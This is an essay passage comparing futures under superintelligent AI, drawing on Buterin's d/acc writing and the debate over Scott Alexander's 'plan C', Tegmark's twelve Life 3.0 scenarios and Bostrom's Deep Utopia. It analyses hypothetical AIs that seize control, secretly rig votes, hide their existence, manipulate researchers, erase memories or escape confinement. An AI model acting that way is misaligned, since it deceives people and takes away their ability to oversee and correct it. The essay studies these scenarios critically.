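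If most people never had much control over their civilisation, a caretaker AI would take less from them than Buterin implies. An office worker whose employer and government hardly notice her opinions might reasonably prefer a Mind that at least listens. But Buterin and Nielsen also describe people steering the systems they live in. Buterin credits the recovery of the ozone layer to international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, and says markets alone would not have achieved it. Nielsen cites asbestos and CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer) as things people decided to restrict, and says humans are "actually quite good" at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones.

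These examples show that people can have real control without constantly exercising it. No individual saved the ozone layer, and most people never thought about it, but governments were able to notice the damage, agree on a remedy and enforce it. Unlike the Minds, present-day systems depend on huge numbers of people who can refuse, resign, strike or vote. An AI that needed nobody's cooperation would therefore be a change for the worse, even though Nielsen is right that people are less free than they like to think.

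His further criticism also applies to d/acc. He recalls the Eloi and Morlocks of H. G. Wells and says that people may benefit enormously from technology and yet be subject to it, so that it becomes "something done to them". He sees this in all the recent programmes of technological optimism, though less in Buterin's than in most. Experts could also arrange clean air and secure software for people without involving them. Better defences make people harder to coerce, but do not by themselves give them a say in decisions.

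### The far-away emperor

Buterin's objection to the Minds closely resembles what he writes about human rulers. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despotic emperor has limited attention and must work through local officials who dilute his orders. Buterin admits that distance can also shelter local bullies, but it leaves places where opponents can hide, regroup and eventually change things.

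Modern transport shrank these distances, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could now remove the limit on attention. In 2023, OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let an elite of 500, or a board of five, keep a whole country under tight control. A government could allow a protest to go ahead, identify everyone who came and quietly pursue them later. Robot armies would remove another check, because human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to carry out atrocities. A dictator could decide to invade a country while drunk at ten in the evening and have the invasion under way by midnight. Nielsen wrote that he had largely missed the point that even dictators have needed some political legitimacy to fight a war, and that they may not need it for much longer.

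Nielsen was less sure about surveillance. Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans, and it puzzles him that they do not behave much worse. The usual explanations are that companies cannot imprison anyone and that customers can leave, but he finds neither fully convincing. This suggests that the means of oppression do not always lead to oppression. Buterin can accept that, since he is worried about what happens if those in central power do become oppressive and people have nowhere left to regroup. A regime with this technology might stay "locked in" forever.

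Banks thought that states and corporations would struggle to hold on to ships and habitats in space, because these have to be nearly self-sufficient, and that some degree of anarchy was close to inevitable. He wrote that repression has to win every time, while the rebels "need only triumph once". Buterin thinks that one complete victory for repression could leave a defeated people without another chance. Whether they would get one depends a good deal on whether surveillance can reach everywhere that rebels can.

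Dividing power among AIs would not meet Buterin's objection to humans becoming pets unless people also got some of that power. He considers a world in which many superintelligent AIs keep one another in check. He doubts that it would be stable, but says that even if it were, humans would still be pets. He also rejects the Culture, although it has many Minds and no emperor.

### What agency came to mean

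In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent, down from about 10 per cent the year before. On those figures people will probably survive, so the kind of world they would live in matters a great deal. He asked whether AI was "the next big tool" or "the alternative to man". He also said he took seriously the fear that attempts to control AI would produce a totalitarian world government. Putting all the power into one organisation would create a Big Brother that nobody could escape, even in space.

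*d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) gives Buterin's fullest account of agency. He wants people to be able to shape their own destinies without active interference from fellow citizens, governments or superintelligent machines. He also wants them to have the knowledge and resources to do so. These are the negative and positive freedom of the liberal tradition, and he connects them with John Stuart Mill's emphasis on education and liberty. He insists that protection must not depend on good people or good AIs being in charge.

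Taken literally, this account implies that people in the Culture come close to having agency, because the Minds seldom interfere with them and supply unlimited knowledge and resources. To rule out the Culture, Buterin has to mean either that people must shape their destiny together as well as individually, or that, as Pettit holds, they are unfree whenever someone *could* interfere with them at will. The rule against relying on good AIs suggests the second meaning. But elsewhere in the essay he criticises people who want to decentralise technology without favouring defence, partly because decentralisation alone would not stop humanity as a whole from losing power relative to AI. He evidently still cared about collective control, though his definition of agency leaves it vague.

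The 2025 essay also shows what sort of care he welcomes. He imagines an epidemic in 2042, when a person with a weak immune system has an AI assistant that runs on their own device, from code anyone can inspect. It uses air-quality data to recommend the safest places to go. About 60 per cent of people follow basic precautions, and the outbreak fades within two months. The AI is looking after its user, but the user can ignore its advice. Buterin wanted the law to encourage AI of this kind. One option he discussed was to hold users liable for harm their AI does, which would favour systems that strengthen human thinking over systems that act on their own.

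He acknowledged that the earlier essay's proposals for superintelligence had seemed disconnected from the rest of d/acc, and that he had said little about how to slow dangerous technology down. He thought the most compelling criticism came from AI safety researchers, who argued that there might be only three years until general AI and another three until superintelligence, so better vaccines and voting tools would not arrive in time.

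By May 2026 Buterin was also worried that people might give up agency without anyone taking it. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, an interview for the venture capital firm a16z, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom. They also discussed the danger of relying too much on automated systems, and the need to keep learning and thinking for oneself in a world that pushes people towards "autopilot". This concern has more to do with personal choice than with who governs, though a population that had lost the habit of thinking for itself could hardly govern.

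### A trusted laboratory

Six months later Buterin turned to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), a plan that some people concerned about AI safety favour. Under SURA, people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Buterin had admired since his teens, had published *Against SURA*. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander still supports a global pause and objects only to campaigns that push SURA primarily or exclusively.

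Alexander wanted to keep open a fallback called plan C, which Buterin summarised in *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026). The companies that take alignment seriously would race to widen their lead over those that do not. Just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, they would agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They would release it at the last possible moment before the others caught up.

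Buterin concedes that the plan makes perfect sense from the inside, and claims only medium confidence in his own view. But he thinks it amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist case for racing. Both assume that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", and conclude that we should build it first. He appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it helps people who are right more than people who are wrong, whereas violence helps both equally. Buterin sees no such asymmetry in a race for superintelligence. Each side in a conflict may have good reason to think it is right, and someone who imposes their own idea of justice on everyone else can become hard to distinguish from someone who is merely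 selfish.

D/acc relies on the same distinction. A decisive lead in AI can be used for almost anything, and whether it does good depends entirely on who holds it, while the effect of a defensive technology depends less on its holder.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports several of Buterin's practical objections to Plan C. The plan works only if the leading laboratory can align a very powerful AI, separate what makes it safe from what makes it capable, and stay in control during a frantic race. If several laboratories adopted the plan, each might come to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. The pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy, and fewer people would count as trustworthy. Buterin also doubts the promises to share the proceeds. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin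 Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds his view that most people outside the company's home country would have no legally binding claim to anything. He would rather spread defensive AI tools widely, and suggests dividing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation holds them all.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he favours bargains in which everyone wins. His first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and his second is a pause among the more careful companies. If both fail, he does not see why the better side should surrender. Similarly, he thinks countries should do everything they can to avoid war, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons,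 but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what makes AI different. He imagines drug cartels in Mexico arming themselves to overthrow the government. Another group of citizens arms itself to do so first, and promises to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that had just defeated the cartels would not reward this group. In another of his examples, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, one of them only to stop the other.

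Alexander wins one point in this exchange, because a principle about what would happen if everyone behaved well does not settle what to do when others are already behaving badly, as they are in all his examples. But the Ukrainian army defends a country whose citizens can vote its leaders out, whereas the people plan C is meant to protect never chose the laboratory and could not dismiss it. Even if the laboratory succeeded and its AI was as kind as a Mind, a few people would have decided everyone's future without asking the rest.

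## Control and happiness in Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story in which a few people decide everyone's future without giving anyone else a say. A team called the Omegas secretly builds a superintelligent AI named Prometheus. Smolin's review of the book, *The Prospects of the Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity* (2020), recounts how they keep it off the internet and use it to take over first the world economy and then politics, until a single power governs the planet for the first time. Several of the twelve aftermath scenarios depend on what the Omegas do next. If they worked out how to give Prometheus the goal of a flourishing human society and then put it in control, it could become a "benevolent dictator". If Prometheus later hid and erased people's knowledge of it, it would become a "protector god". If the Omegas never let it out, it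 would be an "enslaved god". They might also use it to strip the world of modern technology.

Tegmark treats control and happiness as separate matters from the start. Before describing the scenarios, he asks readers seven questions, including whether they want humans or machines in control, and whether they want to maximise positive experiences, minimise suffering, or "leave this to sort itself out".

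The table below shortens Tegmark's one-line descriptions, which Conn reproduces. Tegmark's book has its own table of the scenarios' properties, but the last two columns below are my reading of his chapter.

| Scenario | In one line | Who decides where humanity goes | How people fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Mostly the AIs; people run their own zones | Anything from bliss to squalor |
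| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules that most people welcome | The AI | In great comfort, though many find life pointless |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without property, on a guaranteed income | People | Well |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence stops anyone from building another and does little else | People, on all questions but one | As well as they manage by themselves |
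| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier and lets them feel in control | The AI | Well, with some avoidable harm |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Whoever holds the AI | Anything from utopia to brutal oppression |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | The AI | Nobody survives |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy children | The AIs | Very well, until the last human dies |
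| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | The AI | Safe and fed, but unfulfilled |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans research towards superintelligence | Nobody; the system runs itself | Under constant watch, not knowing what they lack |
| Reversion | Society returns to pre-modern technology | The survivors, within narrow limits | As simple farmers, exposed to natural disasters |
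| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means first | People, until the end | Nobody survives |

People fare well in some scenarios where an AI rules and badly in some where humans do. "1984" is the clearest case of a human government without collective control. Machines have not taken power and there is no dictator, but Tegmark describes everyone as a pawn in a game whose rules nobody can change.

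"Reversion" is harsher in the chapter than a one-line summary suggests. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everybody who knows any science, and robots raze the cities. The survivors may well govern their own villages, but somebody else made the decision that shaped their world. In "descendants", every human gets an adorable robot child, and people die out feeling that they belong to the luckiest generation ever. But Tegmark points out that over billions of years this differs from "conquerors" only in how the AIs treat the last few generations.

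Three of the twelve are caretaker scenarios in the plainest sense: the dictator, the protector god and the zookeeper.

### The benevolent dictator

Everybody in this world knows that the AI rules. They all have a bracelet or implant through which it can watch, punish, sedate or execute them. In return, they live in luxurious leisure, with no poverty or disease and hardly any crime. The AI's goal is to work out what utopia would be for creatures with our evolved preferences, and then to build it. Its makers designed it not to simply maximise reported happiness, because it could do that by putting everyone on a morphine drip.

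Since people want different things, the AI has divided the Earth into sectors. In the knowledge sector, people can learn anything they are capable of learning, or ask the AI to lead them close to a beautiful insight and let them find it themselves. The party sector has drugs without side effects. People in the traditional sector live off the land with no fear of famine. In the virtual sector, the AI feeds, exercises and washes people's bodies while their minds are in virtual worlds. There are also sectors for art, gaming, wildlife and various religions, and a prison sector. Hypersonic transport makes it easy to spend a week on the laws of physics, a weekend at parties and a few days at the beach.

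Universal rules forbid people in every sector to harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Local rules enforce the morals of a particular sector. People who break a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment. Tegmark gives the example of two women who become lovers in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail, or leave and never see their friends again unless the friends leave too.

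He also writes that anyone who suffers in this world does so by their own free choice, but his example counts against this claim. The women did not choose the rule, and any who grew up in that sector did not choose to live there. The AI teaches all children that they may move, which helps, but both options it offers the women are bad.

Some inhabitants wish humans had more say over their society but keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others want guns, more children than the AI allows, or permission to build their own superintelligence. Many are outraged by what happens in other sectors and want to impose their own morals there. Human control can therefore hurt people too. If humans took power back from the AI, the two women might find that no sector would accept them.

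The remaining drawbacks concern purpose. More and more people move to the sectors that offer any experience they like, and many come to regret always getting what they want. Tegmark compares them to a character in Julian Barnes's *A History of the World in 10½ Chapters* who spends eons on food, golf and sex with celebrities and finally asks to stop existing. People can still climb rocks or rediscover scientific laws, but they know that the AI has already done the science and would give them anything they tried to make.

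The four questions therefore have fairly clear answers. People have no collective control, and they know it. They have much personal choice about where and how to live, though not about children or weapons. They have almost no effect on anything beyond their own circle.

### The protector god

The protector god also tries to make people happy, but it treats feeling in control of one's life as a large part of happiness. It therefore stays hidden and intervenes only in ways that preserve this feeling. Tegmark finds it similar to the "Nanny AI" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed, except that the protector god hides.

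It works through small nudges. Had it existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that everybody attributed to luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention while she slept.

The protector god's need for secrecy limits how much it can help. People would attribute one tyrant's stroke to chance, but they would become suspicious if every would-be tyrant had one. Tegmark compares the AI with the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who knew in advance about German submarine attacks on Allied convoys but acted on only a fraction of the warnings so that the Germans wouldn't realize their code was broken. The protector god must similarly keep the number of accidents, cancers and wars close to what people would expect without it. It could lower that number slowly, since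 a cure that arrived after decades of research would not raise suspicion. But it could have supplied the cure at the beginning, so it would be letting people die of the disease in the meantime to keep its existence secret.

For the same reason, people have much less advanced technology than the dictator's subjects. They can use only what they can understand and reinvent with hints. The AI may even hold them back so that they never become able to detect it.

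Some religious thinkers have argued that a good God allows suffering to leave people some freedom. The protector god allows it because *perceived* freedom makes people happier overall. Tegmark does add that the AI "mostly" lets people make their own decisions. In a town with such an AI, most votes would probably be genuine, because the AI would have no reason to rig them. But it would rig any vote that threatened to make people a lot less happy, and nobody would find out. The inhabitants would not have collective control, because they could not reverse a decision they didn't know the AI had made.

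People may make more of a difference here than under the dictator. If the AI withholds a cure, a scientist who discovers it saves patients whom nobody else was going to save. But her work makes this difference only because the AI withheld the cure, and if the AI gave her the idea in a dream, it deserves much of the credit.

### The zookeeper

In this scenario an all-powerful AI keeps some humans for much the same reason people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Keeping them takes very little of the AI's resources. The AI provides food, safety and just enough variety to make the humans interesting to watch. Zoos today exist to please the visitors more than the pandas, so Tegmark expects human life there to be less fulfilling than it could be. The humans feel like zoo animals and sometimes lament their fate.

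The chapter describes a second way humans could end up in the zoo scenario, which the one-line summaries leave out. If the designers of a friendly AI told it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, it might confine them to a "happiness factory", keep them entertained with virtual reality and drugs, and use the rest of the Earth and the cosmos for something else. These humans might not lament anything. On the pleasure theory of wellbeing, they could be better off than anyone under the dictator, and only a theory that counts things other than pleasure can explain what has gone wrong. The dictator's makers foresaw this problem and ruled out the morphine drip.

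People in either zoo have no collective control and hardly any personal choice, and nothing they do matters to anyone outside. They presumably don't feel in control, unless the virtual reality makes them believe they are.

### What separates the three

Tegmark compares the three AIs using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which has food and safety at the bottom. The zookeeper attends only to the lowest levels, the dictator aims for education and fun, and the protector god puts meaning and purpose first. The comparison covers wellbeing but not power, which the AI holds in all three cases.

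| | Benevolent dictator | Protector god | Zookeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective control | No | No | No |
| Personal choice | Wide, within strict rules | Wide, with secret nudges | Very little |
| Felt control | Over daily life, not over society | Yes | No, unless virtual |
| Making a difference | Hardly ever | Sometimes, where the AI holds back | No |
| Wellbeing | Great comfort, often little purpose | More purpose, less comfort and safety | Basic needs only, or pleasure only |

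The dictator and the zookeeper differ mainly in how much wellbeing they provide. If the dictator lost interest in human flourishing and adopted the zookeeper's goals, it would close the sectors and move everyone into smaller quarters. People would be much worse off, but they would have no less power over the AI, because they had none before. They would also lose most of their personal choice, which they had only because the dictator thought it was good for them. The dictator would have withdrawn that choice whenever its view of human happiness changed.

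If the dictator AI decided instead to become a protector god, it would take off the bracelets, erase everyone's memory of its rule and withdraw most of its technology. Some people would then die of diseases it could cure. The rest would hold elections and believe they governed themselves, although the AI could still overrule any result. They would mainly gain the feeling of control, and the AI would accept these losses to give it to them.

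Tegmark supposes that feeling in control makes people happier overall, so a believer in the pleasure theory might well prefer the protector god. A woman who wants to govern, and not just feel that she does, can't do so under either AI, but under the dictator she at least knows that she doesn't govern. If understanding one's own situation is on the list of things that make a life go well, the protector god deprives everybody of something important.

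Buterin's complaint that people would live as an AI's pets applies to all three. It fits the zookeeper most obviously, but Tegmark also calls the dictator's Earth "a highly enriched zoo environment", and people under the protector god are like animals in a nature reserve whose wardens stay out of sight. People don't decide where their civilisation goes in any of these worlds, so an objection about collective control gives no reason to prefer one to another. That seems a limitation, since almost anyone would rather live under the dictator than under the zookeeper. Buterin could easily agree, but he would have to appeal to comfort or personal choice, and the Culture already offers plenty of both.

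Someone who values human control as insurance might find one difference between the dictator and the protector god. People would at least notice if the dictator turned cruel, though they could do nothing about it. The protector god seems kindest, but its failure would be hardest to detect because people might blame bad luck or each other.

### Keeping more control, at a price

In the enslaved god scenario, people are supposed to get the benefits of superintelligence while remaining in charge. Tegmark thinks that some AI researchers aim for it by default, and he quotes Tom Dietterich, then president of a leading association of AI researchers, who said in 2015, "Machines are our slaves." But only some people may be in charge. In a table of Tegmark's scenarios, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) describes the AI as a slave that carries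 out the wishes of "our own human elites". Those who control the AI might abolish disease, or they might keep other people as gladiators.

Good people who control a superintelligence may not stay good. A single leader acts efficiently, but power corrupts, and succession is risky. Leaders who are open to outsiders can learn from them, but the AI might also influence the leaders' values. Tegmark observes that most organisations fall apart within years or decades, and that only the Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years. If several groups each held an enslaved superintelligence, the group that thought it had the strongest one would be tempted to strike first.

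Confining the AI creates two further problems. The more people fear that it will escape, the fewer of its inventions they can use, because it is safest to build only what they understand. And if the AI is conscious, they are keeping it in something like solitary confinement and making it obey its inferiors forever. They might avoid the second problem by building an AI with no experiences. Tegmark considers that a risky gamble, because if such an AI broke out and eliminated humanity, there might be nobody left in the universe to experience anything.

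The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as it can, an idea Tegmark credits to his friend Anthony Aguirre. It might first manipulate people by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination, then distract researchers who persist, and finally erase their progress from their memories. People otherwise run their own affairs, perhaps indefinitely, with the help of robots slightly less intelligent than they are. But they can never change their minds about superintelligence, and without its help they may never leave the Solar System. The gatekeeper would also do nothing to stop a famine, a war or even human extinction, as long as nobody built another superintelligence.

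The gatekeeper guards people against one danger by forbidding a single thing, and it leaves everything else to them. The chapter presents the protector god next, as a possible improvement, since people willing to accept that protection might also want an AI to look out for them generally. They would then lose control, because an AI that keeps them from harm has to overrule them whenever they are about to harm themselves.

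People in the libertarian utopia control little beyond their own property. Superintelligent AIs own most of the "machine zones", and no one can challenge their power. The wealth gap between them and ordinary humans is much larger than that between Bill Gates and a homeless beggar. In "human-only zones", residents have banned the most capable machines and live roughly as people do now, but with less poverty and better medicine. In "mixed zones", many people have turned themselves into cyborgs or uploads, and most landowners have sold a little land to the AIs in return for a permanent income.

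This scenario is the closest to Buterin's hope that people will merge with machines. Tegmark doubts that it would come about, because he expects engineers to build superintelligent machines before they can upload a human mind, just as they built aeroplanes more than a century before they built a good mechanical bird. He also doubts that it would last, because the AIs would not need the people whose property they respected. The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggests that the AIs would be grateful to the species that created them. Tegmark replies that human beings owe their existence to their DNA and still use birth control. While the scenario lasted, people with property would have a lot of personal choice, but nothing would protect those without it from servitude. A psychopath could legally buy an uploaded copy of his enemy's mind and torture it.

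The egalitarian utopia gives people the most control of the four, because it contains no superintelligence. Tegmark takes it from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). Robots build whatever anyone asks for from free designs, and a monthly income stops people from hoarding. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* reports that this scenario came out best in Tegmark's poll. But it still limits personal choice. A network called Vertebrane links the brains of willing people, and it can briefly disable their limbs if they seem about to commit a crime. The robots do nearly all the work, and people assume that robots are not conscious and deserve no rights.

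The egalitarian utopia's greatest weakness is that it may not last. Brain does not explain why nobody in the novel has built a superintelligence, and Vertebrane might become one as people keep improving it. A large group, the Vites, already live almost entirely in virtual worlds and show no interest in having physical children. If everyone joined them, humanity would die out, even though people were content and free to choose otherwise throughout.

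### What the list leaves out

Tegmark chose the twelve scenarios to cover a wide range and admits that the list is incomplete. Smolin thinks they cover only a tiny part of what could happen, and notes that Tegmark does not generally try to say which are more likely. The exception is nuclear war. Tegmark calculates that if the chance of an accidental nuclear war is one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years is about 99.995 per cent.

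The most important omission is a scenario in which people give up control gradually. Most of the scenarios begin after somebody has won or lost control. Tegmark comes closest when he worries that AIs in the libertarian utopia could buy up human land plot by plot. A parent might sell to save a sick child, and residents of a human-only zone might campaign, with some discreet encouragement, to allow such sales. Every sale would be voluntary, and nobody would decide that humans should own nothing. People would not lose control on any particular day, so they might not know when to object.

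The list also has few mixed arrangements. In the twelve scenarios, people never put a superintelligence in charge of part of public life, such as managing a town's river, while keeping the power to dismiss it. Later writers have filled some of these gaps. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* includes a future in which a few firms control an AI but society sets its values, and another in which many groups, or perhaps everyone, control a superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations has developed scenarios in which AI stops improving for a while, or in which companies concentrate power in their own hands.

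Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 possible futures by how much control people keep and how well they fare, and finds that most involve surrendering control. This is a count of futures people have imagined, so it doesn't measure how likely they are. A single axis for control also can't distinguish the dictator from the protector god. Both would sit near the bottom of the scale, although only people under the dictator know who rules them.

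### What Tegmark wants

Tegmark did not name a favourite scenario in 2017. He reported that his friends and colleagues agreed only that the choices were subtler than they looked, and that people who liked a scenario usually found something in it that bothered them. He wanted readers to ask what *should* happen instead of passively asking what will happen. He also put the question to the public, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of nearly 15,000 people.

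Smolin places Tegmark in the movement for beneficial AI, whose members hold that the outcome of superhuman AI depends on which AI people build, who controls it and how. The movement stands between those who think superhuman AI would be bad in any case and those who think it would be good. Before the book appeared, Tegmark suggested in an interview with the journalist David Pogue, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, that perhaps ordinary people should have a say in who controls the technology. He added that there are some people he would not want in charge of it.

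In 2017, Tegmark was pessimistic about humanity refusing to build dangerous machines. He thought only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology broadly, because any nation that kept developing it would grow rich and strong enough to take over the rest. He cited the First Opium War, in which China, which had invented gunpowder, lost to Britain, which had developed firearms more aggressively.

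In October 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The institute also published polling that month that showed public support for strict rules. The proposed ban does not quite contradict what he wrote in 2017, since it covers one kind of AI and is much narrower than giving up technology in general. But his argument about nations that carry on developing a technology applies to superintelligence at least as strongly as to firearms. A ban would require governments to monitor one another closely enough to catch violations, without building the surveillance state of his "1984" scenario.

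He has also objected to leaving the matter to companies. In February 2026 the US Department of War gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the limits it placed on military uses of its AI. Tegmark responded that no company's policy should determine whether people are safe and keep their basic rights, and urged lawmakers to write such limits into law. He objected to people having to depend on the policy, not to its content, much as Pettit objects to depending on a kind master. Tegmark was speaking only of companies, but the same reasoning would count against the benevolent dictator and the protector god, however well they treated people.

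## Purpose in Bostrom's Deep Utopia

Tegmark's benevolent dictator gives people almost everything they ask for, but many of them still find life pointless. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) studies that complaint in isolation by supposing that everything else in his solved world has gone well.

### What the thought experiment leaves open

In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom names three obstacles to a solved world: alignment, the use of obedient AIs for war and oppression, and the treatment of digital minds that may deserve moral concern. He says *Deep Utopia* "just brackets all of that", but that most effort should still go into reaching such a world.

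Readers have therefore had to guess who is in charge, and their guesses differ. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander suggests that a benevolent superintelligence might run the world and upload everyone into a virtual universe. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, takes the book to be about creatures much like Bostrom who have "full eternal control" of AI that does everything better than they can. Bostrom wrote in an early description of the book that we would develop superintelligence safely and "govern it well", which favours Hanson's reading, though he did not say which of us would govern it. Almost everything Bostrom writes about purpose applies whether people have no collective control, as in Alexander's picture, or complete control, as in Hanson's. He is mainly interested in whether people make a difference and how well their lives go. He assumes that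 people have a great deal of personal choice and can change their surroundings, bodies and even desires at will.

### From losing jobs to losing hobbies

*Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, by Smith, describes the book's five kinds of utopia. The first and most modest has excellent government and culture. The second has plenty of everything, and in the third nobody has to work. In the fourth, the "post-instrumental" utopia, no practical task requires human effort. Smith illustrates the difference between the third and fourth with Bill Gates, who does not have to work but still has to brush his teeth. In the fifth, the "plastic" utopia, people can also remake themselves however they like.

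Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs to machines that do all paid work better and more cheaply than people. A few jobs might survive because customers want somebody conscious to do them, but Calum Chace points out in his review that conscious machines could take those too. Wanting more would not keep people in work either. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people several times richer would barely need to work. Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps only a quarter less, because they spend so much on outdoing one another. Two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht, for example, can compete forever. People in a solved world might still have such wants, but they could not satisfy them by working.

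Bostrom considers this problem "relatively superficial", according to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom's answer is a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy conversation, sport, nature and the arts.

Deep redundancy is worse, because it affects leisure, parenting and self-improvement too. Suppose a woman runs every morning to keep her heart healthy, look fit, sleep well and clear her head. Bostrom imagines nanobots, microscopic machines that condition the body overnight, which could make her just as fit without running. A drug could clear her head. If she thinks that cold mornings teach her discipline, an AI could edit her brain to give her that discipline. She may still run, but her only remaining reason would be whatever she likes about running itself. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis reports that Bostrom finds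 a large practical component in many activities that people call valuable in themselves. These activities lose their appeal when nobody's efforts help any more.

Unlike the runner, a parent who carries on might harm someone. Davis describes an AI nanny who is "flawed in all the right ways" and responds perfectly to the child's feelings. If the child would be better off with this nanny, then what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" always does some harm. A mother could reply that her daughter wants *her*, and that no machine can be her. This is a good reply if the daughter does want her mother, but a child raised by a machine from birth may want the machine. Chace adds that raising children would fill only a small part of a very long life.

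Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He wonders whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" without that necessity.

### Five layers of defence

Bostrom proposes "five rings of defence" against emptiness, as quoted in The Independent: pleasure, the texture of experience, "autotelic" activity (activity for its own sake), artificial purpose and "sociocultural entanglement". Each adds to the ones before it. Alexander reads them as answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

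Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly. At technological maturity it would not have the squalor and after-effects of a drug habit, and he suspects it might be the most important single thing a utopia could offer. But pleasure does not give people a way to make a difference. It could at most give them the feeling of making one, since, as Alexander notes, anyone able to produce bliss in a brain could also produce the sense of deep meaning that people report after mystical visions. Bostrom himself sees a limit to what such engineered feelings can do. He discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his mind to delight in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer's life is still boring even though he no longer feels bored.

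Texture gives pleasure an object. People could enjoy beauty, understand deep truths or admire goodness, with minds far better equipped for it than ours. Bostrom notes that some traditional ideas of heaven are like this. Someone who understands a real theorem also has more than a person in Nozick's experience machine, because she is in touch with something outside her own mind. But she makes no difference to the theorem, which was already true and already known to other minds.

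The third layer adds activities that people do because they enjoy them, such as playing duets, watching birds or building sandcastles. Delegating these to a machine would miss the point. Such pleasures need not wear out. Bostrom imagines someone drinking her 162,330th cup of tea on her 200th birthday, and sees no reason why it should be worse than one she drank a century earlier. She makes a difference only in the trivial sense that nobody else can drink her tea for her. If she wants to matter to the world, these activities won't make her matter and will do little to make her feel that she does.

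People can create artificial purpose by adopting a new goal, which can include limits on how they achieve it. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into eighteen holes using a club, so carrying it there by hand would not achieve it. Climbers could already take a helicopter up Everest, but that would not count as climbing it. People in a solved world could build similar restrictions into their goals, so that pursuing them still took effort and skill and could end in failure. The golfer's efforts affect her score, and she may feel that a great deal depends on it, but they change nothing outside the game.

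Alexander doubts that even this much would survive. If scientists knew everything about genes and training, and a computer could calculate exactly how much each weightlifter would lift in two years, the competition would come down to who had missed the fewest training sessions. A lifter might lose because he had gone to his mother's funeral. If athletes could also replace their bodies, the richest might buy the best one. Players could agree to ban such bodies and leave the computer switched off, but they would then have to decide which advantages were unfair. Alexander expects most sporting talent to go into arguing about that.

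Only the fifth layer clearly lets people make some real difference again. In Bostrom's simplest example, A wants B's wishes to come true, and B wants A to do something herself. A machine cannot do it for her, because then B would not get what B wanted. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, gives the example of a wedding guest who lets an AI write his speech and may disappoint the couple even if the speech is very good. Similarly, a people cannot keep up some traditions by having robots perform all the rituals. Alexander adds the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

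Bostrom expects such reasons to matter more in a solved world than they do now. He calls them "quiet values" and says that today's emergencies hide them the way the sun hides the stars.

But this layer depends on people continuing to want things specifically from one another. Bostrom admits that AI companions might become better friends than most humans, and he is unsure whether the usual disgust at this idea reflects anything deeper than upbringing. If people came to prefer the machines' company, they would need each other less, which would weaken the only layer that restores their ability to make a real difference.

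### Natural and artificial purposes

Bostrom calls a purpose artificial when people make up a goal in order to have something to pursue, such as getting a golf ball into a hole. Natural purposes exist for other reasons. Curing a disease is a natural purpose today because sick people need a cure.

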